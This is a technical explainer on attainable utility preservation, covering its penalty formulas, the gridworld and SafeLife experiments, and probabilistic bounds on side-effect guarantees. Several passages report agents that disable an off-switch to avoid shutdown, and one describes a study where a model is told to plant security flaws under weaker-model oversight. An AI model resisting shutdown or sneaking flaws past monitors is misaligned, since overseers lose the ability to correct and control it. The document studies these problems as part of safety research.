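# Sampled auxiliary rewards and impact guarantees over whole classes of reward functions

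## How auxiliary rewards measure lost options

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The designers write a reward for the task, and AUP subtracts a penalty from it whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue certain other goals, which the designers may choose at random. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the method and found that it reduced damage in small simulated worlds, even though the random goals carried no information about what the designers wanted.

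Such a penalty covers a handful of goals, but the people who rely on it usually care about any goal that somebody might later want to give the agent, or at least any goal of some broad kind. How far protecting the handful also protects the rest is a mathematical question, and the answer depends largely on how that broad kind is defined.

### States, rewards and attainable utility

Researchers model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a factory robot, a state might record where the robot stands, which machines work and whether there is paint on the floor. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and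 action.

A reward of 1 received t steps from now counts as γᵗ. With γ = 0.996, the default in the 2019 experiments, a reward 100 steps away keeps about two thirds of its weight, and a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 1/(1 − γ) = 250.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Different policies collect different amounts of discounted reward, and the highest expected amount that any policy can obtain from state s under reward R is the attainable utility of R at s, written V(R, s) here. Textbooks call the same quantity the optimal value. A close relative is Q(R, s, a), the expected discounted reward of an agent that takes action a now and from the next step on does whatever is best for R:

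Q(R, s, a) = R(s) + γ · (expected V(R, s′) over the next state s′)

The attainable utility V(R, s) can measure options because it doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do. For example, if R gives reward for arranging flowers in vases and a robot smashes the last vase while crossing the room, the attainable utility of R drops, even if nobody had ever asked that robot to arrange flowers.

### Why measure options at all

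It is hard to prevent side effects by listing the bad ones and penalising each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes this difficulty as a version of the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, a housekeeping agent should clean the dining room without radically rearranging the furniture, and its designers could keep adding such conditions forever. The "true" reward function includes all of these conditions, but the designers cannot write it down.

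A blanket ban on irreversible change does not work, because some tasks require such change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that breaks a vase standing in its shortest path with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase was avoidable. A penalty that grows with the size of the damage is more flexible than a ban, because the task reward can outweigh it.

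To decide what the penalty should measure, Turner and his co-authors start from the observation that specifying a reward is a repeated game. The designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. A robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, but one that breaks an expensive machine may put the corrected goal out of reach. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) makes this a formal claim that an agent that can learn the true objective only after a delay should meanwhile keep its ability to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that side effects matter because the agent may get other tasks later in the same environment.

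Nobody knows the true objective, so nobody can compute its attainable utility. AUP therefore assumes that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hampers every goal that needs its products. If the assumption is right, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the true one. The word "often" comes from the AUP paper, which supports the claim with experiments rather than a theorem.

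### The AUP penalty and relative reachability

An auxiliary reward is a reward function that serves only to measure what the agent could still achieve. The agent does not receive it. The designers choose N of them, R₁ to R_N, and assume that the agent has a no-op action ∅, which amounts to doing nothing for one step. In the 2019 version the penalty for action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q(Rᵢ, s, a) − Q(Rᵢ, s, ∅)|

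and the agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σᵢ Q(Rᵢ, s, ∅).

Each term of the penalty compares how well the agent could pursue one auxiliary reward, Rᵢ, if it acts now with how well it could pursue Rᵢ if it does nothing now. The number λ sets how much the penalty weighs against the task.

The penalty is divided by Scale because the size of a reward function is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten multiplies the penalty by ten without changing which behaviour is best for any of them, and the division cancels that factor. It also makes λ easier to interpret. An action that ends the episode leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary reward, so Penalty equals Scale and the agent loses exactly λ of reward. The division does not cancel a constant added to every auxiliary reward, since the constant raises Scale but leaves the differences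 unchanged. Designers can avoid this by dividing by the penalty of a mild reference action instead. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues drop Scale and divide the sum by the number of auxiliary rewards, which makes the penalty easier to analyse.

The agent has to learn a separate Q for each auxiliary reward, so designers have a reason to keep N small. An older method instead tracked every state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Their relative reachability penalty is the average, over all states y, of the drop in reachability between a comparison state and the current one, with rises counted as zero. They proposed it because earlier methods measured only whether the agent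 could return to one particular state, so those methods penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

Relative reachability is a special case of the AUP scheme. It uses one auxiliary reward per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else (a state indicator). The attainable utility of this reward equals the reachability of the state if the agent can collect the reward only once. Otherwise, an agent could sit in the state and collect 1 at every step. In their comparison, Turner and colleagues handled this by clipping the indicator values to lie between 0 and 1. This auxiliary set is systematic instead of random, and the method needs a reachability for every pair of states, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Its inventors acknowledge that the exact form is intractable beyond gridworlds, the small simulated rooms of square cells used in most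 of this work.

### The baseline, and the direction of change

Both methods compare the result of an action with a baseline state, normally the state that would have resulted if the agent had followed a default policy such as doing nothing. If designers use the starting state as the baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. In one of the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, it takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. If designers use the state that would have resulted from doing nothing since the beginning, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase breaks in the baseline. AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes both incentives but can miss delayed effects, so implementations often simulate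 a period of inaction after both acting and doing nothing. The stepwise baseline can still fail to encourage an agent to prevent harm that its own earlier action set in motion. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, but once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so it gains nothing by closing the door. A baseline of inaction can also be dangerous in itself. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, so spilling any amount of coffee seems acceptable by comparison. Any guarantee stated relative to a baseline has these weaknesses.

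The other choice is whether to penalise all changes in attainable utility or only decreases. Turner and colleagues penalise all changes, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct goal, because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose that doing nothing leads to shutdown. An agent that has been shut down can pursue none of the auxiliary rewards, while one that disables the switch can pursue them all, so disabling it raises attainable utility and incurs no decrease-only penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the do-nothing-throughout baseline, agents with a decrease-only penalty disabled the switch, and agents with a penalty on all changes did not. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalising improvements can get in the way of changes people want. Only decreases matter for measuring lost options,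 and a limit on the size of all changes limits decreases too.

### From an average to a guarantee

Write s₀ for the baseline state and s₁ for the state after the action. The loss for a reward R is

L(R) = (1 − γ) · (V(R, s₀) − V(R, s₁)),

with expected values in place of V where the outcome is uncertain. If R always lies between 0 and 1, its attainable utility lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ brings the loss to at most 1. A loss of 0.1 is equivalent to giving up 0.1 of reward at every step forever. A negative loss is a gain. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, normalises in the same way.

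The AUP penalty translates directly into these terms. When the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, the reward for the current step is the same whether the agent acts or not, and it cancels. The averaged penalty is then γ/(1 − γ) times the average of |L(Rᵢ)| over the N auxiliary rewards. An agent that keeps its penalty low therefore secures something of the form

(1/N) · Σᵢ |L(Rᵢ)| ≤ ε.

A guarantee has a different form. Let C be a reward class, meaning the whole set of reward functions for which somebody wants protection, such as all weighted sums of certain features of the state. A class-wide bound is a number ε with

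L(R) ≤ ε for every R in C,

and the best such number is the largest loss over the class (strictly, the supremum). It takes a single badly affected reward to break the bound, however many others come through unharmed.

If the average loss over N sampled auxiliary rewards is at most ε, the loss for any one of them is at most Nε, since the whole sum might come from one term. With thirty auxiliary rewards and an average loss of 0.02, the loss for one of them could be 0.6. Bounding the loss for a reward outside the sample requires a further premise, either about how the designers drew the sample or about how other rewards relate to the ones in it. Turner supplies a statistical premise by treating the penalty as a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate by random sampling) of the average change over a probability distribution of rewards. The largest loss can still exceed that average.

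In some environments, we can bound the loss for a whole class of reward functions without sampling. If the agent can certainly get from s₁ back to s₀ in k steps, then for any R between 0 and 1 it can return, collecting nothing on the way in the worst case, and proceed as it would have from s₀. It keeps at least γᵏ of the value it could have had, so the loss is at most 1 − γᵏ for every such R. With γ = 0.996 and a return trip of ten steps, this is about 0.04. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this in the 2020 paper that covers gains as well as losses, for two states that can each reach the other. If an action destroys something permanently, the agent cannot return to s₀, and the argument gives only the trivial bound of 1.

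Robust optimisation is an established way to seek a class-wide bound. It picks the behaviour with the best worst case over a feasible set of reward functions. The 2019 and 2020 AUP papers both set it aside because designers may be unable to specify that set. This objection is fair, and it applies to every class-wide bound, because somebody has to specify the class C and the bound doesn't protect a true objective outside it.

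### Why a verifier needs the stronger statement

The difference between the two inequalities matters most to people who want proofs about AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes approaches with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which establishes a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification could be "No reward in C loses more than ε". The world model would then be the MDP's transition function, and the verifier would have to bound the largest loss over C.

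"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. At level 3, the tester fills in a test template at random to get more coverage. At level 9, the verifier produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with a formal proof that this probability is zero as a special case. The paper argues that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Checking an action against a few random auxiliary rewards looks much like level 3. The paper also warns that a proxy which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. This seems to apply to AUP, whose agent searches for actions that score well on the task and leave the N sampled attainable utilities unchanged. That search will not rule out actions whose damage doesn't affect those utilities.

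### An example with three outcomes

A small example shows the gap. From the baseline state, the agent can settle permanently in outcome a, b or c. One action destroys c, leaving only a and b. Moving into an outcome takes a step, but the discount for that step is small enough to ignore.

A reward function here is just three numbers between 0 and 1. Settling in a pays R(a) at every step forever, which is worth R(a)/(1 − γ), and the factor in the definition of loss turns this back into R(a). The best the agent can do before the action is the largest of the three numbers, and afterwards it is the larger of R(a) and R(b). So

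L(R) = max(0, R(c) − max(R(a), R(b))).

| R(a), R(b), R(c) | Best before | Best after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss is positive only for rewards whose single best outcome was c. The reward in the second row gives c almost the same value as b, but its loss is zero because attainable utility depends only on the best available option. Removing an option can never raise the maximum, so in this example a penalty on all changes equals a penalty on decreases alone.

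If the designers use the first two rows as their auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty for destroying c is zero, even though the attainable value of the reward in the last row falls to zero. State indicators work better because one of them is the reward in the last row, but the penalty averages the losses over all three indicators and is only 1/3. With a hundred outcomes instead of three, destroying one gives an average loss of 0.01 over the hundred indicators, while the largest loss is still 1.

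## What experiments with one to thirty random rewards found

The main evidence that a few random auxiliary rewards can protect other goals comes from a 2019 study in small gridworlds and a 2020 study in a much larger simulated game. In both, AUP agents caused less of one kind of damage than ordinary agents did. Neither study measured the loss for a broad sample of other rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about class-wide bounds.

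### Five small gridworlds

In the 2019 study, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five levels, each of which gives the agent one way to go wrong:

- In Options, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- In Damage, the direct route runs into a pacing human.
- In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, so it cannot reach the goal without resisting shutdown.
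- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and it should not put the vase back afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a human, and the agent should leave it alone.

The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this penalty. It therefore scored 1 if it completed the task without the side effect and −1 if it completed the task with it.

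For each trial, the researchers drew a fresh set of auxiliary rewards, 30 by default. Each reward assigned every state a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned a table of Q values for each auxiliary reward by trial and error. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed the policy that looked best under the penalised reward for another 2,000. Over 50 trials, the agent learned to get the best outcome in every level except Correction.

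The researchers then varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough. In *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), a blog post about both experiments, Turner notes that small auxiliary sets worsened results most on the Options level, which had significantly more states than the other levels.

Turner and colleagues take the small number as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated across rewards. Without that correlation, they argue, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". But an auxiliary reward can work without resembling that instruction, as long as it loses value when the crate gets stuck. Once the crate is stuck, the agent can't reach any state where the crate is somewhere else.

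A rough calculation, ignoring travel time, shows how the size of the side effect matters. If it cuts off half of all states, each uniformly random auxiliary reward has an even chance of losing its best state and so registering a loss. The chance that none of five such rewards registers a loss is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the side effect cuts off only 1% of the states, that chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Five rewards may therefore have been enough in Options only because the side effect there was large.

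The level was also an easy test because the safe route reduced the agent's discounted reward only slightly. With γ = 0.996, a three-step detour, for example, lowers the discounted value of the goal by about 1.2%, so a small difference in penalty can be enough to change the route. The penalty could still be too weak, and side effects reappeared in Options at small values of λ. Performance there also fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary Q values became harder to learn.

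### How much the random rewards contributed

Turner and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. They compared AUP with relative reachability, an ordinary agent with no penalty, and four variants of AUP. The model-free variant is the learning agent described above, which compares acting with doing nothing for a single step. Standard AUP and the other three variants planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. Each of these three variants changes one design choice. One uses the starting state as the baseline, another uses the state after doing nothing throughout, and the third penalises only decreases.

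| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, do-nothing-throughout baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
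| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Every agent with a penalty passed Options and Damage, the two levels about harm to things in the room, whether it used thirty random rewards or one indicator for every state. Relative reachability failed Correction and Offset, and AUP agents with random rewards failed in the same way when they adopted its design choices. With a decrease-only penalty, they disabled the off-switch, and with the do-nothing-throughout baseline, they put the vase back on the belt.

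Turner and colleagues therefore credit AUP's better results to its design choices. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised all changes. They did not test that combination, but Krakovna and colleagues had earlier found that penalising all changes stopped their agents from disabling the switch, which is consistent with this expectation.

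Model-free AUP's failure on Correction shows that even an ideal auxiliary reward can fail if the agent compares an action with only one step of inaction. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 at every step while the agent is switched on. An agent that disables the switch now can collect 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the default γ. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so its Q value is γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty is the difference, 1. If the agent instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. The planning agents made roughly this comparison, because they simulated several steps of inaction before calculating the auxiliary values.

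The gridworld study is good evidence for the stepwise baseline and for penalising all changes. It is weaker evidence that a small random sample can represent a large class of reward functions, because the environments are so small. According to the blog post, Correction has only about 19 states, so the default thirty random rewards outnumber the indicators that relative reachability would use there.

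### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

If AUP worked by tracking which states the agent can reach, larger worlds should need many more auxiliary rewards. The 2020 study tested this in SafeLife, a suite of game levels with billions of states. The game builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Some levels contain green patterns that the task reward ignores, and the agent should leave them unchanged.

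Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In the three append tasks, the agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in prune-still-easy it earns reward for removing red cells. Append-still levels contain more green cells than append-still-easy levels. In append-spawn, special cells also produce new yellow cells at random.

Assigning a random number to every state would not work here, because the agent could never learn the resulting Q function. The researchers instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the screens it saw to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder compressed each screen to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what that number would represent. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q values for this reward. In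 the final 3.9 million steps it learned the task under the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The study also included a simpler variant without an autoencoder. It shrinks the screen to a coarser image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with random weights between 0 and 1. The comparison agents were two trained with PPO and DQN, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with no side-effect penalty, and a "naive" agent that receives a penalty for every cell that differs from the initial state. The AUP agents also learned with PPO, so the plain PPO agent is the natural one to compare them with.

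The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one arrangement has to move to become the other. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

| Task | AUP side effects (PPO = 100%) | AUP task reward | Side effects with random projection |
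|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | above PPO | about the same as DQN |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar to PPO | about the same as PPO |
| append-still | 63% | below PPO | slightly worse than AUP |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO | 52% of PPO |

These are impressive results for a single reward that nobody designed. In append-spawn, the most chaotic of the four tasks, AUP earned more reward than PPO and disturbed fewer than half as many green cells, while the naive agent usually earned no reward. The naive agent competed well with AUP in the static tasks, causing fewer side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still, although it earned less reward. Its penalty does not involve attainable utility, and Turner and colleagues point out that in static levels this penalty closely tracks the green-cell score. A low score on those levels is therefore not specific evidence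 in favor of measuring options.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers trained AUP on four randomly generated sets of eight levels for each task and tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. They report that performance seems sensitive to which levels the generator produced. They also tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, the task with the best side-effect result. In a separate sweep on that task, AUP with its default settings had "just over half" of PPO's side effects instead of 27.8%. The sweep averaged over different runs, and this alone seems to have nearly doubled the figure.

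NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published five reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer considered it ground-breaking but recommended treating it only as a proof of concept, not as a thorough evaluation of AUP against its competitors. Another noted large overlaps between the results of different methods and asked what a reduction in the side-effect score would mean in a more realistic environment. A third complained that the draft had no baseline with a random auxiliary reward. The published paper has the random-projection variant, which is close to such a baseline.

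The reviewers asked whether an agent trained for longer could "overfit" the single auxiliary reward and start to cause more side effects. It might find plans that earn task reward but damage many things that its one learned Q function doesn't register. The main comparison stopped at five or six million steps, so it cannot rule this out.

### Correlated values and the rival explanations

Turner and colleagues attribute the success of a single auxiliary reward to a correlation between the attainable utilities of different rewards. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for a wide range of rewards, and that an action with this broad effect will often lower it for any one reward chosen. In the blog post, Turner describes the common factor as the agent's power over the future. Shutdown is the clearest case because it cuts off almost every goal at once.

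A NeurIPS reviewer objected, apparently to an earlier wording of this passage, that it conflates variation between auxiliary rewards with variation between harmful actions. The objection matters for guarantees. Suppose that nine out of ten harmful actions lower the value of every reward, and the tenth lowers the value of only a few. The attainable utilities are then strongly correlated across actions, and an agent that avoids lowering one auxiliary value will usually behave well. But the tenth action may not lower that value, in which case nothing discourages the agent from taking it, and that one action can be enough to break a bound over the whole class of rewards.

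The researchers inferred even the average correlation from the agents' behaviour rather than measuring it directly. A direct test would draw many new rewards, compute their attainable utilities before and after an action, and check how often those utilities fell together. This is feasible in the gridworlds, where optimal values can be computed exactly. In SafeLife it would require training a new network for each reward, and errors in those networks could be mistaken for real differences in value.

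The SafeLife paper also suggests that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent toward its task during learning. This would be surprising for a randomly generated reward, but it fits the learning curves. In append-still-easy, AUP started training on the task 1.1 million steps later than PPO but reached PPO's level of reward at about the same time.

Shaping could have reduced side effects by helping the agent finish episodes sooner, which would leave it less time to disturb things. In append-spawn, AUP's episodes were 67% as long as PPO's. AUP had 39% of PPO's side effects per episode and about 58% per step, so shorter episodes could account for part of the improvement. They cannot explain the improvement in append-still, because AUP's episodes were longer there, averaging about 780 steps to PPO's 472. AUP still had only 63% of PPO's side effects per episode,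 or about 38% per step. Shaping therefore probably explains more of AUP's task reward than of its reduction in side effects.

Another possibility is that the encoder provided useful structure. An autoencoder has to reconstruct whole screens from its compressed code, so it has a reason to represent whatever varies most between screens, and that may include large patterns of living cells. A random weighted sum of pixels has no such tendency. Turner and colleagues suggest this explanation for append-still-easy, where the projection did much worse than the encoder. But the projection removed 48% of PPO's side effects in append-spawn, and the authors conclude that AUP works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative rewards. (The same passage of the paper also lists the projection among the agents that did "extremely poorly" in append-spawn. This is probably a slip, since the discussion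 section says that it worked well.)

Some of the gap between the two rewards, however, may come from the strength of the penalty rather than from what the rewards represented. The paper's table of settings lists λ = 0.001 for the projection, while λ rose to 0.1 for the encoder. The two rewards also have different scales, so the same λ would not have made the penalties equally strong.

### Why more auxiliary rewards did worse

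In the gridworlds, larger sets of auxiliary rewards reduced side effects. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tried sets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the append-still-easy task and got surprisingly poor results with 4 and 8. They leave open why this happened, and why one reward is enough in SafeLife when the much smaller Options level needed about five.

Poorly learned value functions are one plausible cause. The paper reports a related effect when the encoder compresses each screen to 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and the auxiliary reward is a random weighted sum of them. In most of the settings tested, more dimensions went with more side effects, and the higher-dimensional rewards were harder for the agent to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this difficulty makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer reward from the effect of a badly estimated Q function. A richer reward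 can still work in at least some runs, since Turner's blog post, which predates the paper, describes good results with one random weighted sum over a 16-dimensional encoding.

The design of the sweep may also explain some of the puzzle. The researchers varied the number of auxiliary rewards but kept the encoder at its default of one dimension. By the paper's description, every auxiliary reward was then either the encoder's output or that output multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Scaling a reward this way doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, so eight such rewards all represent the same goal. With exact Q functions, the average penalty over all eight would equal the penalty for one of them with a different λ.

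If the experiment followed this description, the larger sets contained no additional goals. The worse results would then come from a change in the penalty's strength or from errors in the separately trained networks. These errors don't cancel out in the average, because the penalty uses the absolute value of each network's difference. The sweep is therefore poor evidence that protecting more goals makes an agent less safe, and it doesn't show that one goal is enough to represent the others. Testing either claim would require several different rewards with equally well-learned Q functions and matched penalty strength.

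The results were more reassuring when Turner and colleagues varied the number of training levels, from 8 up to a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but at each setting even the worst AUP configuration had a lower side-effect score than PPO. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### What the green-cell score leaves out

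The SafeLife score measures only the disturbance of green cells. Turner and colleagues define the true reward to include people's preferences about the green patterns, so they argue that a low score preserves the value of the true reward by construction. The study therefore checked only one kind of reward outside the auxiliary set. An agent could wedge a crate into a corner, or destroy yellow patterns that someone might later want, without affecting its score. The gridworld study has the same limitation, because each level records only the one side effect that the researchers had in mind.

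The discount factor further limits what the SafeLife experiments tested. It was 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away keeps only about 5% of its weight, compared with two thirds in the gridworlds. Episodes often lasted several hundred steps, but the auxiliary values would barely change if the agent lost something that takes it 100 steps to reach. In a 2021 addition to the blog post, Turner wrote that he still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for systems less capable than humans, but that he expected trouble with effects far away from the agent, because these need not change its auxiliary values at all.

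### Later tests

Direct replications with random auxiliary rewards seem to be rare, and Turner's 2022 thesis repeats the SafeLife figures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a panel of weaker models, each of which scores a proposed action and a cautious baseline action. The method also adjusts λ during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a target set by the user.

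The test used 300 software-repair tasks, in which a stronger model was sometimes told to include a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a flaw. With a target of 5%, the actual rate was 5.0%. But the share of tasks solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 12.0% for an agent that always chose the cautious baseline.

The theorem behind the method holds for any sequence of situations, even an adversarial one, and in this respect is much stronger than anything the earlier experiments support. But it limits the average of one harm that the overseers can observe after each action, and it assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that every other action receives some penalty. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The theorem doesn't protect a whole class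 of future goals, and scores from models that judge a proposed action are not evidence of whether attainable utilities are correlated.

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to the original AUP, using true optimal Q values as the auxiliary values. The environment is a gridworld where eight species live in the cells and their numbers vary with the seasons. With λ fixed at 0.2, AUP harmed some animals on 22.5% of its steps and earned a total reward of 62. The adaptive version had almost the same rate of harm, 22.9%, and earned 70. This is evidence for adjusting λ as conditions change, but not about random rewards, because each of the eight auxiliary rewards directly penalised harm to one of the species.

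## What a random sample proves about the average, most rewards and all rewards

If an action barely changes the attainable utility of every sampled auxiliary reward, designers could take this as evidence that the average loss over the whole reward class is small, that most rewards in the class lose little, or that none loses much. A sample of one to thirty rewards, as in the experiments, gives little support to the claim about the average and somewhat more to the claim about most rewards. It supports the claim about all rewards only with an added premise about how rewards relate to one another.

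Turner and colleagues' theorem about AUP shows that the agent's learned values converge, which implies nothing about rewards outside the auxiliary set.

General statistics can fill part of the gap. The calculations below assume that designers draw N rewards independently from a fixed probability distribution P over the class and compute each loss exactly. They also assume, for now, that the action is fixed before the draw. The gridworld rewards were drawn independently from a uniform distribution. SafeLife's single auxiliary reward came from an encoder trained on game screens, so it isn't a draw from any stated distribution over goals, and these bounds don't strictly apply to it.

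### The average loss

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true mean. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the two differ by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−2Nt²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for t gives the margin

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

The AUP penalty is proportional to the average of |L(Rᵢ)|, and each |L(Rᵢ)| lies between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 1.36 for one auxiliary reward, 0.61 for five and 0.25 for thirty. The margin for one reward is uninformative because the average can't exceed 1. With thirty rewards and a sampled average of 0.02, the true average could be as high as 0.27.

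Designers worry only about underestimating the loss, so they can use a one-sided version of the inequality, which lowers the margin for thirty rewards to 0.22. The margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so a two-sided margin of 0.05 requires 738 rewards, and one of 0.01 requires 18,445.

### Most rewards

Suppose that a share q of the rewards, as measured by P, would lose more than ε. One random draw misses all of these rewards with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is greater than 1 − δ^(1/N), this probability is below δ. So if all N sampled rewards lose at most ε, designers can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

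(share of rewards that lose more than ε) ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N).

| Auxiliary rewards N | Margin on the average loss, 95% confidence | Limit on the share that lose more than ε, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 45% |
| 30 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 0.08 | 1% |

For large N, the limit in the last column is close to 3/N. The 95% describes the sampling procedure. If an action harms a larger share of rewards than the limit, at most 5% of possible samples would contain none of the harmed rewards.

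This result also improves on Hoeffding's bound when no sampled reward loses anything. With a sample of thirty, at most 9.5% of all rewards then lose anything, and none can lose more than 1, so the average loss is at most 0.095. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.25 because it doesn't use the fact that every sampled loss was zero.

### The scenario approach

Control engineers have long used this kind of reasoning. Tempo and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, derived explicit sample sizes for checking control systems whose parameters are uncertain. The scenario approach uses sampling to choose a design as well as to check one. If an engineer wants a controller that works for all of the infinitely many values an uncertain parameter could take, the engineer samples N values and finds the best design that works for those.

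Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, prove that, on average over possible samples, this design fails for at most a share d/(N + 1) of the values, where d is the number of adjustable quantities in the design. They say the design works for "many – but not all" cases.

The reason is easy to see when the only adjustable quantity is a threshold that designers set to the largest sampled loss. If they draw thirty-one rewards and set one aside at random, its loss exceeds the other thirty only if it is the largest of all thirty-one, which has a probability of at most 1/31. So on average, at most about 3% of rewards have a loss above the largest in a sample of thirty. With d adjustable quantities, at most d of the sampled cases can determine the best design, which leads to the bound d/(N + 1).

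Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, turn this average into a bound at a chosen confidence level. The probability that the design fails for more than a share q of cases is at most

Σ C(N, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For d = 1 the sum is (1 − q)ᴺ, the same expression as before. It follows that designers don't have to fix ε in advance and can simply use the largest sampled loss. The same sample proves less about a design with more adjustable quantities, because an optimiser has more ways to fit that design to the sample. To certify a share of 1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, an engineer needs 1,146 samples for one adjustable quantity and 2,942 for ten.

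These theorems require a convex problem, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. This excludes most neural networks. *Training with Hard Constraints*, a 2026 paper about networks that certify the safety of randomly disturbed systems, avoids this problem by adjusting only the last layer's weights in the step that provides the guarantee. An AUP agent's search over policies isn't convex in this sense either, so the scenario theorems don't cover it.

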